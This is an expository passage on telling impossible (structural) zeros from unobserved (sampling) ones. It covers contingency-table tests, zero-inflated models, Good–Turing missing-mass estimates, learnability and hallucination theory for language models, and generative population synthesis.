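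One of their examples compares defects from three machines under three supervisors, where nobody could detect one machine's defects during one supervisor's shift. Their test gives a p-value of 4.8%. Fisher's test needs a complete table, so an analyst would have to drop either that supervisor, which gives 31%, or that machine, which gives 9.8%.

Exact tests do not solve the problem of missing estimates, however. Fienberg and Rinaldo explain that when a table has no maximum-likelihood estimate, every table the exact test considers has zeros in the same cells that prevent the estimate from existing. The test therefore gives no information about what those cells might have contained. The number of tables can also be enormous. For a survey of 124 people about images of climate change, West and Hankin estimate that there are about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> tables, so they examine a random selection.

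### Letting a probability be zero

The methods so far require the analyst to decide whether a cell is possible before fitting the model. Consonni and Pistone instead give some prior probability to the cell being possible and some to it being impossible. Their table of Alaskan cancer cases has two structural zeros and eight other cells, including the empty cell for women with stomach cancer. They treat each model as a mixture of versions in which different cells have a probability of exactly zero, and assume each of the eight cells has a 10% chance of being impossible.

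They use this to test whether sex and type of cancer are quasi-independent. The standard test gives a p-value between 2% and 3%, which is moderate evidence against quasi-independence. In a conventional Bayesian analysis, which treats all eight remaining cells as possible, the data are only 1.8 times as probable if sex and cancer type are related as if they aren't. If the analysis allows that some cells may be impossible, the ratio rises to about 6. On Harold Jeffreys's scale, this moves the evidence against quasi-independence from "poor" to "substantial".

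The ratio rises because an impossible cell can support only the hypothesis that sex and cancer type are related. Under quasi-independence, each cell's probability is a row factor times a column factor. The table includes men with stomach cancer and women with lung cancer, so neither factor for women with stomach cancer can be zero. If sex and cancer type are related, that cell alone can be impossible, which would explain why it is empty.

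However, this explanation is false, since women do get stomach cancer. The analysis starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the cell is possible. If it is, then under the uniform prior that Consonni and Pistone chose, each cell holds an average of one patient in eight, and the chance that none of the 292 patients falls in this one is only 2.3%. In the model that lets sex and cancer type be related, the probability that women cannot get stomach cancer is therefore about 83%. If the analysis leaves out that possibility, the ratio goes back to 1.8.

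The method is more useful when nobody knows whether a cell is possible, but its answer then depends heavily on the prior. It is also hard to compute for large tables. Even this small table has 255 possible patterns of zero and positive cells before the test of quasi-independence restricts them. For larger tables, Consonni and Pistone recommend using outside knowledge about which cells might be impossible.

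### Estimating how many zeros are structural

Zero-inflated models estimate how many zeros are structural without having to identify which ones. Lambert (1992), in *Zero-Inflated Poisson Regression, With an Application to Defects in Manufacturing*, describes factory equipment that produces almost no defects when it is properly aligned. When it is misaligned, the number of defects follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events that happen at a constant average rate. A batch without defects could come from aligned equipment or from misaligned equipment that happened to produce none.

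Suppose an ecologist looks for newts in 1,000 ponds. She finds none in 600 ponds and an average of 2.31 newts in each of the other 400. Some of the 600 may be ponds where newts cannot live, while others may be habitable ponds where she happened to find none. If p₀ is the chance of finding none in a habitable pond, the number of habitable ponds is about 400/(1 − p₀). *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* uses the same formula to estimate how many species a survey has missed, but warns that the formula is not very helpful by itself because p₀ is also unknown.

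To get p₀, the ecologist has to assume a form for the counts in habitable ponds. A Poisson distribution would suit ponds that all have the same average number of newts. A geometric distribution, which has more zeros and a longer tail, would suit ponds whose averages vary widely. She can choose either distribution so that the ponds with newts have an average of 2.31:

| Assumed form | Chance of finding none in a habitable pond | Habitable ponds | Ponds where newts cannot live | Expected ponds with exactly one newt |
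|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 13.6% | 463 | 537 | 126 |
| Geometric | 43.3% | 705 | 295 | 173 |

Changing only the assumed form nearly doubles the number of structural zeros, although the 600 zeros and the average of 2.31 stay the same. The full set of counts would help her choose between these two forms, because they predict different numbers of ponds with exactly one newt. But other forms can predict the same counts for the ponds with newts and different numbers of structural zeros among the empty ones. If newts could live in all 537 ponds but each pond averaged only one newt per 10,000 surveys, she would have a 95% chance of finding none in any of them.

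Ecologists have argued over the same problem in estimating how many animals they never caught. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that if some animals are harder to catch than others, reasonable models can predict almost identical catches from populations of very different sizes. Even a very large sample would not show which model is right. Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, in *On identifiability in capture-recapture models*, replied that the data can determine population size within several common families of models. Both results hold. Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture-recapture models*, accepts that the data can determine population size within a family, but not when the family itself is in doubt.

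Some recent methods assume less. *Efficient estimation for flexible spatial zero-inflated models with environmental applications* (2025) proposes a model that does not require the analyst to specify a complete distribution for the counts, so the analyst cannot choose the wrong one. Ponds where newts are extremely rare would still be a problem.

Extra information about each case helps only if the analyst knows what it affects. Tomo, Eguchi and Yoneoka (2026), in *Zero-Inflated Logistic Regression Models with Shared Design*, study yes/no outcomes, such as whether a person catches a disease. The probability of a "yes" is the chance that the person is susceptible times the chance that a susceptible person catches it. If both chances are modelled using age and income, swapping their formulas leaves every prediction unchanged. An analyst may learn from the data that one chance rises with age and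 the other falls, but not which one rises. Earlier work showed that including a continuous variable that affects only one of the two chances solves this problem, but the analyst has to know of such a variable.

Tomo and colleagues also prove that ignoring structural zeros can reverse a conclusion. If older people are much less likely to be susceptible, but those who are susceptible catch the disease more easily with age, an ordinary analysis can make age look protective.

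In practice, a "structural" zero sometimes marks an outcome that is very unlikely rather than impossible. *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Conflict Occurrence and Fatalities in Ethiopia* (2025) fits a zero-inflated model to deaths in conflict events and interprets the structural zeros as events not expected to kill anyone, such as peaceful demonstrations. People sometimes die at demonstrations that began peacefully, so a planner should not take these zeros to mean that deaths are impossible.

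Researchers may also disagree about whether there are extra zeros to explain. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in individual biological cells. A zero can mean that the gene was inactive or that the equipment missed its molecules. In *Bayesian model selection reveals biological origins of zero inflation in single-cell transcriptomics*, Choi, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe studies that attribute the extra zeros to the equipment and fill in the supposedly missing values, and others that find no excess. They found an excess in several datasets and attributed it mainly to biology. If they are right, filling in those zeros would erase real differences between cells.

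### Who decides which cells are impossible

In zero-inflated models and Consonni and Pistone's method, the counts influence the judgment about which cells are impossible, though only through an assumed form or a prior. In most of the other methods, the analyst makes that judgment before the calculation starts, but sometimes a software default settles it. According to the manual that Fienberg and Rinaldo quote, SAS's log-linear procedure treats every empty cell as a structural zero by default. An analyst who forgot to change this default for the squirrel monkeys would have ruled out v displaying to t along with v displaying to itself.

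Even an analyst who knows the subject well may find it hard to decide which cells to treat as impossible. West and Hankin analyse 128 marriages among the Purum, an isolated people in India with five clans, or sibs. Purum tradition forbids certain marriages, including those within a sib, and West and Hankin mark eight cells of the table as structural zeros. Two other cells are empty, but tradition allows those marriages, so they stay in as sampling zeros. The ban on marrying within a sib should give five structural zeros, but it gives only four, because a man and a woman from the Kheyang sib had married each other as a special case and their cell contains a 1. Without that marriage, the cell would presumably have been marked as a structural zero too.

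## What can a learner infer about the unseen from valid examples alone?

The table of Purum marriages lists couples who married, and none who wanted to marry but were not allowed to. Most training data likewise contain things that happened or that somebody wrote, with no list of what cannot happen. A learner can still estimate how much it hasn't seen, but working out which unseen cases are possible is much harder.

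### Estimating the missing mass

Suppose the pharmacist has 3,000 prescriptions on file and wants to know the file's missing mass, which is the chance that the next prescription will be for a combination of drug and dose that isn't there yet. To estimate it, the pharmacist can take out each prescription in turn, treat it as the next one, and look for a match among the other 2,999. There will be no match only if the combination appears exactly once in the file. If 60 combinations appear once, then 60 of the 3,000 prescriptions would have been new, so the estimated missing mass is 60/3,000, or 2%.

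I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on the problem that the Good–Turing estimate addresses while trying to break German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War, according to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012). Good published the method in 1953.

A combination with probability p is absent from n prescriptions with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so it adds p(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> to the expected missing mass. It appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup>, and dividing by n gives the amount it adds to the expected estimate, p(1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup>. The estimate works because these two amounts differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is almost 1 for any combination rare enough to be missing. Over all combinations, the estimate is too high on average, by at most 1/n.

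McAllester and Ortiz (2003), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*, proved that the missing mass is unlikely to be far from its average, whatever the distribution. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use this to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within 3√(ln(4/δ)/n) of the true missing mass. For 95% confidence and 3,000 prescriptions, that margin is 11 percentage points, so the pharmacist can only be confident that the missing mass is below about 13%. With three million prescriptions, the margin would be 0.4 points. The usual error is much smaller. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error between 0.608/n and 0.617/n, which means a typical error of at most 1.4 points for the pharmacist.

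An error of one percentage point matters much more when the missing mass is 0.01% than when it is 20%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator can achieve a small relative error for every distribution. Suppose each file holds 3,000 prescriptions, adults over 200 kilograms account for one prescription in 30,000, and everything else is common. Nine files out of ten contain no such patient and nothing else that appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero. Most of the remaining files contain exactly one such patient, which makes the estimate 1 in 3,000 even though the true missing mass is then zero.

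### What the estimate leaves out

The missing mass is a total that can be spread in very different ways. The pharmacist's 2% might consist of about 200 unseen combinations, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, or about 20,000, each with a probability of 1 in a million. Either way, about 60 combinations should appear exactly once. The number that appear twice would help distinguish the two cases, since we would expect about nine in the first case and almost none in the second. But there are many other ways to spread the 2%, and some would give nearly the same counts, as with the ecologist's ponds.

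The estimate also doesn't show which unseen combinations are possible. If the pharmacist listed a million combinations that no doctor would ever prescribe, none would be in the file and the estimate would still be 2%.

A pharmacist might therefore ask instead how likely the next prescription is to be close to one that appears exactly once. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, studies an estimate of this kind, which again takes out each prescription in turn and checks whether it is close to something that appears exactly once among the rest. Yi proves that the worst-case error shrinks with n as fast as it does for exact matches, even if the neighbourhoods of different prescriptions overlap. However, someone must first decide what counts as close. A tenfold overdose differs from a correct dose by a single zero, so a poor definition of closeness would put dangerous prescriptions next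 to ordinary ones.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the Good–Turing estimate to explain some of the plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations, that language models produce. They consider arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. (A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet had the further training that turns it into a chatbot.)

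The number of birthdays the model has seen only once helps estimate how often it will have to deal with one it has never seen. This doesn't mean that the model forgets the ones it saw once. A well-trained base model's probabilities roughly match how often things occur in the text, which is called calibration, so it states birthdays for unfamiliar people about as often as the text does. But it can't tell which of 365 dates is right, so almost all of these statements are false.

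The full theorem subtracts a few terms from the 20%. If s is the share of the training examples made up of facts that appear once, the error rate is, with a probability of at least 99%, no lower than

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the 20% becomes 18%. With a million examples, the theorem guarantees only about 8%.

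Kalai and Vempala, who proved an earlier version, point out that the argument does not cover every kind of error. Titles of books and articles tend to appear many times in the training data, so when a model invents one, there must be another cause. The argument doesn't apply to arithmetic either, since a model can learn the rules and apply them to sums it has never seen.

A model can also avoid these errors by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums, and otherwise answers "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers' tests discourage this caution. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model would score higher by guessing.

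Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination. If a model gives any probability to statements outside its training data, then with high probability some of it will go to false ones, and more training data alone does not solve the problem. The proof assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, given the data. This is reasonable for a stranger's birthday but absurd for "Snow fell upward" and "Snow fell overnight", even if neither sentence was in the training data. A learner that can tell those two apart has knowledge that the theorem assumes it lacks.

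### Cases with only a few examples

A case that appears once or twice in the training data may be nearly as difficult for a model as one that never appears. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) propose measuring the total probability of all states that appear fewer than a chosen number of times, such as five. They report a total of about 95% both for movement data from wearable sensors and for 275 hospital admissions grouped by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code.

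At the hospital, about 261 of the 275 admissions therefore had a diagnosis that appeared fewer than five times. The paper presents the measure as a Good–Turing method, but these results use plain sample frequencies. Those frequencies give every unseen diagnosis a probability of zero, so the 95% leaves out the missing mass.

The result also depends on how finely the researchers divide the data. In a public dataset of movements, Pal and colleagues split 14 activities into 78 states by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of movement, and the blind-spot mass rose although the data were the same. Dividing the hospital's patients into only "surgical" and "other" would probably reduce the blind-spot mass there to zero. Pal and colleagues take the matching 95% as evidence that thin coverage is a general problem in machine learning. The match is weak evidence, because they used a finer division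 of the sensor data for this comparison than for most of their other results, and a different division would have given a different number.

Thin coverage need not mean poor performance, either. Overall accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on well-covered and thinly covered states, weighted by how common each kind is. If 95% of cases are thinly covered but the model has learned enough from similar cases to get 90% of them right, its overall accuracy will be about 90%.

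### Why examples may never reveal the rule

There is no rule to learn with birthdays. Computer scientists have also studied learners who know there is a rule and have a list of candidate rules. They call a set of valid strings a language, whether the strings are sentences or numbers.

Suppose the valid strings are integers, and the rule is either "all integers" or "all integers from −n up", for some n. The learner sees valid integers one at a time, in any order, and every valid integer eventually appears. After each one, it guesses the rule. To succeed, it must eventually settle on the right rule, whichever rule that is.

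In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold showed that some families of languages cannot be learned from valid examples alone. One such family contains the rule "all whole numbers" and, for every whole number n, the rule "from n up". Suppose an opponent presents 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner names "from 0 up". The opponent then presents −1 and continues with higher numbers until the learner names "from −1 up", then does the same with −2, and so on. If the learner ever fails to name the expected rule, it has failed to learn that rule. Otherwise it keeps changing its answer forever and never settles on "all whole numbers", even though the opponent presents every whole number.

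At any point in this game, the learner faces the same problem as a statistician with an empty cell. Suppose the lowest number so far is −7. Then −8 is a structural zero if the rule is "from −7 up", and a sampling zero if the rule is "all whole numbers". Unless a lower number turns up, the learner can't rule out either explanation, no matter how many numbers it sees.

The problem remains when the examples are sampled at random instead of chosen by an opponent. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) builds on work by the computer scientist Dana Angluin to show that, in families like this one, for every learner there is a distribution that gives it at least a one-in-three chance of naming wrong rules infinitely often. A distribution can also make −8 arbitrarily rare, so no fixed number of examples is enough for every case.

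### Producing valid examples without knowing the rule

A learner does not always need the rule. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan asked whether it could at least produce new valid strings, with only a finite number of mistakes. They proved that it can for every countable family of infinite languages. (A family is countable if its members can go in a numbered list. All rules that someone could write down in a finite text form such a list.)

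This is easy in the example with whole numbers. The learner names a number higher than any it has seen, which is valid under every candidate rule. It never has to decide whether −8 is possible, but it also never produces −8, even if −8 is valid.

Kalavasis and colleagues ask whether a generator could eventually do both, producing nothing invalid while being able to produce every valid string it hasn't seen. If the lowest number so far is −7, there is no safe choice:

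| True rule | Generator produces nothing below −7 | Generator also produces numbers below −7 |
|---|---|---|
| From −7 up | Nothing invalid, nothing missed | Produces invalid numbers |
| All whole numbers | Nothing invalid, but misses −8, −9 and so on | Nothing invalid, nothing missed |

A generator could switch between these policies as more numbers appear, but it cannot always end up with the right one. If it could, a learner could find the rule by checking whether the generator might produce the number just below the lowest one seen. The learner would name "all whole numbers" if so, and otherwise the rule that starts at the lowest number seen. It would then always identify the right rule eventually, which Gold showed is impossible.

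Kalavasis and colleagues prove the same for every family whose rules a learner cannot identify, as long as someone can check whether the generator is able to produce a given string. That is always possible for programs that write one token at a time, as language models do. Allowing the generator to miss a finite number of valid strings makes no difference, at least for generators that eventually stop changing what they can produce. (Developers who generate artificial populations have to make a similar trade-off between feasibility and diversity.)

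The theorem concerns which strings a generator can produce (its support), not how often it produces them, so a generator fails if it has even a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing an invalid string. Ordinary language models give every sentence a positive probability, so they fail by this standard regardless of training. A user would care much more about whether the model produces nonsense once a day or once in a million years.

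### How examples of the invalid help

Kalavasis and colleagues show that the obstacle disappears, for any countable family, if the learner also sees examples of invalid strings. With whole numbers, the learner can guess "all whole numbers" until it sees a number labelled invalid, and from then on guess the rule that starts at the lowest valid number seen so far. If the true rule is "from −7 up", the learner will be right once it has seen −7 and an invalid number. If all whole numbers are valid, it is right from the start, though it can never prove this.

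This suggests that a correction can help a learner much more than another valid example. After a model has learned from text, developers often train it further on judgements of its answers. Kalavasis and colleagues think this feedback could reduce hallucinations without making the model's answers too narrow. However, the theorem requires every invalid string to appear eventually, and human reviewers see only a tiny fraction of what a model might produce.

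### Covering part of what is possible

Complete coverage is demanding, but a generator can achieve partial coverage by taking occasional risks. Suppose it tries −8 once after first seeing −7, then produces only numbers known to be valid until a new lowest number appears. If the true rule is "from −7 up", new lowest numbers eventually stop appearing, so the generator makes only a finite number of mistakes. If all whole numbers are valid, every such guess is valid. If an opponent presents −1, −3, −5 and so on, the generator fills in −2, −4 and −6.

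Kleinberg and Fan Wei showed earlier that, for any countable family, a generator can cover half of the language in this way while making only a finite number of mistakes. No generator can guarantee more than half, because the opponent can present about half of the strings before the generator produces them. The proportion is measured along a ranking of the strings, such as from most common to rarest.

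A model with average coverage of a half might cover common topics well and produce almost nothing about others. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore require good coverage in every sufficiently large region. For some families of languages, an opponent can force this local coverage down to zero. If the strings lie along a line, one generator can still achieve the best possible local coverage for every candidate language. In two or more dimensions, the generator that does best for one language may have to do worse for another, so its designer has to choose which languages to favour.

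In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) study families of languages too large to put in a numbered list. For any error rate above zero, they construct such a family on which a generator can achieve that rate but no lower. For at least one family, an opponent can prevent a generator from ever producing a valid string.

Birthdays show how that could happen. Suppose a language is an endless register of people, each with one birthday, and any such register is possible. Whenever the generator proposes a date for someone new, the opponent adds that person to the register with a different date, so the generator never gets one right. This is an extreme version of the problem that Kalai and colleagues describe, since real birthdays don't depend on what a language model guesses.

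### Learning from related examples

Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013), in *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered*, explain how a child could learn which sentences are wrong without being corrected by adults, by preferring the grammar that gives the shortest description of what the child has heard. The description consists of the grammar and a code for the sentences, in which a sentence with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits.

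One of their examples is that English speakers say "He's taller than she is" but not "He is taller than she's". A grammar that lets speakers shorten "is" everywhere is simpler to state. But it assigns some probability to sentences that nobody says, which leaves less for the others and makes their codes longer. Suppose it wastes 2% of its probability, and an exception to the rule would take 100 bits to state. Without the exception, each sentence takes an extra 0.029 bits to encode, so after about 3,400 sentences the more precise grammar gives the shorter description, and the learner drops the overgeneral rule without ever being corrected.

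This is consistent with Gold's result because Hsu and colleagues assume that a computable process produces the sentences, and they mainly ask the learner for good predictions instead of a final choice of rule. Their ideal learner also carries out a calculation that no computer could complete, so a real learner has to approximate it. However, the method still cannot separate the impossible from the extremely rare. If the overgeneral grammar gave the missing sentences a total probability of one in a billion, the learner would need about 70 billion sentences before adding the exception shortened the description of the data by more than the exception's own length.

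Real language models also learn about constructions that are rare or absent in their training data, and they seem to do so partly from related sentences, much as a statistician estimates an empty cell from the rest of its row and column. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for such related sentences in a Wikipedia corpus of about 2.4 million sentences. They studied 15 points of English grammar using pairs of sentences, only one of which is correct. A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability.

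One pair tests whether the model prefers "themselves" to "itself" at the end of "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". The model has to match the pronoun to "patients" rather than the nearer noun, "couch". Dai and colleagues first estimated how much each training sentence had pushed the model towards the correct choices. They then used hand-written rules to set aside sentences that contained the tested construction. One of the most helpful remaining sentences was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which also uses "themselves" but has no clause between the subject and verb that could cause confusion.

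To check these estimates, Dai and colleagues removed the 60,000 most helpful remaining sentences for each point of grammar and trained the models again from scratch. For all 15 points and all five models, accuracy fell further than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences that helped with a different point of grammar lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 percentage points, so the helpful sentences were not just useful for learning English in general. For most of the points of grammar where they could measure it, the helpful sentences shared grammatical structure with the construction far more often than random sentences did.

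The experiment is good evidence that these models use related examples, but the size of the effect is less certain. The models had 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The largest drops tended to be on points of grammar that the models had barely learned, including one they got right only 31% of the time, worse than guessing. The hand-written rules may also have missed some direct examples. Dai and colleagues cite other studies in which language models failed to generalise to certain constructions.

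Related examples help with grammar because many sentences share the same structure. They would help little with a stranger's birthday, because other people's birthdays don't narrow it down. The worst-case theorems cover unseen cases that are as hard to infer from examples as a birthday or the number just below the lowest one seen, but most of English grammar is easier to infer. However, to pass these tests, a model only has to give the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one, so it could pass all of them without treating any sentence as impossible.

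## Can a generative model produce unseen people without producing impossible ones?

Transport planners often test a new road or bus route on a simulated city. The simulation needs an artificial resident for every real one, with details such as age, job and home, but planners rarely have these details for everyone. A census may give only totals for a few traits, and a household travel survey usually covers just 1–5% of residents. Creating a full artificial population from such a survey is called population synthesis.

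The simplest way to populate a simulated city is to copy survey respondents until there are enough of them. Every copy describes a real person, but any combination of traits that the survey missed will also be missing from the city. Lim, Yun and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis* that this tends to leave out minorities, such as elderly people who live alone in the countryside. A generative model can fill some of these gaps, because it learns patterns from the survey and produces new people who fit them. The planners want it to produce sampling zeros, which are possible combinations missing from the survey, but it will also produce structural zeros, which are impossible combinations.

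### A million records in place of a country

Nobody has a list of every combination of attributes that exists in a population. Kim and Bansal (2022), in *A Deep Generative Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis*, therefore merged three South Korean travel surveys into 1,066,319 records and treated these as the whole population. (Lim and colleagues use the same data but give the total as 1,006,391, apparently by mistake, since their 5% sample of 53,315 people matches the larger total.) Each record has 13 attributes, including age group, type of home, type of work and main means of travel. The attributes could combine in about 197 million ways, but only 264,005 combinations occur in the records.

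A random 5% of the records serves as the survey. It contains 11.7% of the 264,005 combinations. These cover 56.4% of the people, so the other 43.6% have a combination missing from the sample.

Each model learns from the sample and then generates about a million artificial people. Feasibility, which computer scientists call precision, is the share of generated people whose combination of attributes appears in the million records. Diversity, or recall, is the share of people in the records whose combination appears among the generated ones. Copying the sample gives a feasibility of 100% and a diversity of 56.4%. Choosing all 13 attributes at random would eventually produce every combination, but only about one artificial person in 750 would match a record.

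A useful model lies between these extremes, and raising one score tends to lower the other. A model that strictly follows the patterns in its sample mostly repeats the people in it. Following the patterns more loosely produces more of the people whom the survey missed, but also more impossible ones, since the sample contains neither. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that text generators face a similar theoretical trade-off.

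### Staying close to the survey

Kim and Bansal began with two standard kinds of neural network. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress each respondent into a few numbers and rebuild the respondent from them, so new numbers produce new people. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has one part that generates people and another that learns to tell them from real respondents, which gets harder as the first part trains.

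To reduce the number of impossible people, Kim and Bansal added a penalty during training, based on the distance between each generated person and the most similar respondent. They assumed that sampling zeros usually lie closer to the survey data than structural zeros do. The penalty raised the GAN's feasibility from 79.7% to 89.0% but lowered its diversity from 80.2% to 74.7%. A second penalty instead favoured people who were far from the respondents on average, but it raised diversity by only about one percentage point.

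The assumption about distance is often wrong. The simpler version of the method measures the distance between two people only by how many of their attributes differ, so moving a 40-year-old from a flat to a villa counts the same as giving a seven-year-old a driving licence. Kim and Bansal acknowledge the problem, noting that retirement can make people in neighbouring age groups very different. They also tried a distance based on a network trained to fill in missing attributes, which might capture such differences better. With that distance, the GAN's feasibility rose less, to 84.6%, and its diversity fell less, to 77.7%.

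A better model can improve both feasibility and diversity. Tang, Lu and Feng (2025), in *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models*, used a diffusion model. During training, a program adds random noise to the respondents' records in 1,000 small steps, and a network learns to remove it. The network can then turn pure noise into a record for a new person. Without a distance penalty, this model reached a feasibility of 81.1% and a diversity of 83.8%, both higher than the standard GAN's. The gain in feasibility is small, though, and Tang and colleagues took the GAN's scores from Kim and Bansal's paper instead of running it again.

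### What text might add

The survey data records age groups and means of travel as codes, and these models have no other information about what the codes mean. This matters most for small groups. People aged 86–90 make up 0.42% of the Korean records, or about 224 people in the sample. Taxis are the main means of travel for 0.31% of people of all ages. If the oldest group used taxis at the same rate, there would be a 50% chance that none of the 224 did. The sample might therefore provide no evidence about whether such people exist, but plenty of ordinary text mentions elderly people who take taxis.

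Lim and colleagues hoped that a language model would have learned such things from text. They used a version of GPT-2 with 82 million parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. They rewrote each survey record as short sentences, one for each attribute, and trained the model further on these. The model generates a person by writing one attribute at a time, and each attribute depends on those before it.

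The order of the attributes can therefore matter. Lim and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network to the sample and took the order from it. The network is a diagram of which attributes depend directly on which others. In it, education comes before age, and age comes before having a driving licence. The resulting model reached a feasibility of 95.3%, compared with 73.6% for their own VAE and 81.4% for their GAN. Its diversity was 76.0%, about five percentage points lower than that of the VAE and the GAN.

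| Method | Reported by | Feasibility | Diversity | Different combinations generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the sample | Lim and colleagues | 100% | 56.4% | 30,837 |
| Standard VAE | Kim and Bansal | 71.8% | 81.0% | 355,277 |
| Standard GAN | Kim and Bansal | 79.7% | 80.2% | 279,336 |
| GAN with distance penalty | Kim and Bansal | 89.0% | 74.7% | 155,586 |
| Diffusion model | Tang and colleagues | 81.1% | 83.8% | 288,862 |
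| GPT-4o, given a few examples | Lim and colleagues | 84.6% | 50.2% | 40,666 |
| GPT-2, attributes in random order | Lim and colleagues | 90.8% | 80.3% | 180,504 |
| GPT-2, order from Bayesian network | Lim and colleagues | 95.3% | 76.0% | 120,541 |

Using the Bayesian network to order the attributes did not clearly improve GPT-2. It gave higher feasibility but lower diversity than random order, and a slightly lower score on a measure that combines the two (84.6% against 85.2%). GPT-4o is much larger and was trained on far more text, but it received only a few survey records as examples in its prompt. It kept producing typical people and covered less of the population than copying the sample would have.

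It is unclear how much of GPT-2's success came from what it had learned from text. Lim and colleagues did not train the same network on the survey alone, which would have been the most direct test. Versions of GPT-2 with 355 million and 774 million parameters did no better than the small one, although they had probably learned more from text. Longer training on the survey raised feasibility and lowered diversity, which suggests that much of the feasibility came from the survey. Generating people one attribute at a time, with all the earlier attributes available, may work well even without any knowledge from text.

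The language model was also bad at producing people in the right proportions. Its error in the distribution of single attributes, such as age group, was nearly eight times the GAN's. A planner who used it would get a city of mostly plausible people, but too many of some kinds and too few of others.

### Counting people and following their trips

Diversity scores usually don't capture this problem, because one generated person is enough to cover a combination shared by hundreds of real people. Abbasi, Patterson and Farooq (2026), in *Feasible and Novel Synthetic Population Generation with Tabular and Sequential Travel Attributes*, propose a count-aware score that credits generated people with a given combination only up to the number of real people who share it. If ten real people share a combination, the score counts three people when the model generates three, but only ten when it generates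 50.

They tested this on a 2018 survey of 162,588 people in Montreal, using seven attributes. A 1% sample contained 628 of the survey's 4,282 combinations, so 3,654 were sampling zeros. A standard GAN recovered 60.0% of these. Abbasi and colleagues then changed its training to favour different outputs for different random inputs, which stopped it from producing so many near-copies. The best version for this purpose recovered 70.6% of the missing combinations, and its feasibility rose from 89.8% to 91.9%. By the count-aware score it recovered only 57.9%, since it often produced the missing kinds of people in the wrong numbers. (These scores are not comparable with the Korean diversity scores, which count people and not combinations.)

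Abbasi and colleagues also generated each person's trips for the day, with a departure time, purpose and means of travel for each trip. This allows another kind of error, because trips that are each ordinary can together form an impossible day. For example, a person who takes the bus to work cannot drive home in a car left at the house.

One study compared a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, with an older network called an LSTM. One test looked at the means of travel on three trips in a row. Starting from the same artificial people, the LSTM recovered 68% of the real sequences missing from the sample, and the transformer 64%. But 15% of the LSTM's sequences never occurred in the full survey, compared with 4% of the transformer's.

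### Writing the rules down

An analyst can list the forbidden combinations instead of relying on a model to learn what is impossible. Hu, Reiter and Wang (2014) did this for American households in *Dirichlet Process Mixture Models for Modeling and Generating Synthetic Versions*. Their model sorts households into types, then sorts the people within each type of household into further types. The rules require each household to have exactly one head, aged at least 16, and children to be younger than their parents.

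An obvious way to apply such rules is to fit the model without them, then reject every generated household that breaks one. Hu and colleagues tried this on a sample of 10,000 households with two to four members, taken from a larger set whose proportions they knew. They compared this method with ignoring the rules and with applying them while fitting the model. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals.

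| Households with | True share | Rules ignored | Rules applied after fitting | Rules applied during fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one parent | 18.6% | 23.0–24.7% | 41.2–43.5% | 20.8–22.8% |
| A spouse present | 66.7% | 43.8–45.9% | 39.8–42.2% | 63.0–65.8% |

After the model was fitted, rejecting the impossible households more than doubled the share of one-parent households. Every remaining household was possible, but rejection made both estimates worse than ignoring the rules did.

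This can happen because some kinds of household break the rules more often than others. Suppose a model generates 80 couples for every 20 single parents. Couples have more ways to break a rule, since the model might give the head of the household two spouses, or a spouse aged eight. If half the couples and a tenth of the single parents break a rule, removing them leaves 40 couples and 18 single parents, so single parents make up 31% of the households instead of 20%.

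Hu and colleagues' own method corrects for this during fitting. The program generates households until it has enough possible ones, then adds the impossible ones to the real data and fits the model to both. It repeats this thousands of times, so the model learns to produce extra couples to replace those that the rules will remove. This takes a lot of computing because the program had to generate roughly 80 impossible households for every real one.

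Rules from outside the data are particularly useful when privacy prevents a model from using the exact counts. *AIM* (McKenna, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that adds random noise to tables of counts before fitting a model to them, so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. An empty cell might then show a count of 2, and a cell with one person might show −1, which leaves the model with even less information about which cells are impossible. An analyst could supply a rule such as the minimum driving age without revealing anything about anyone in the data.

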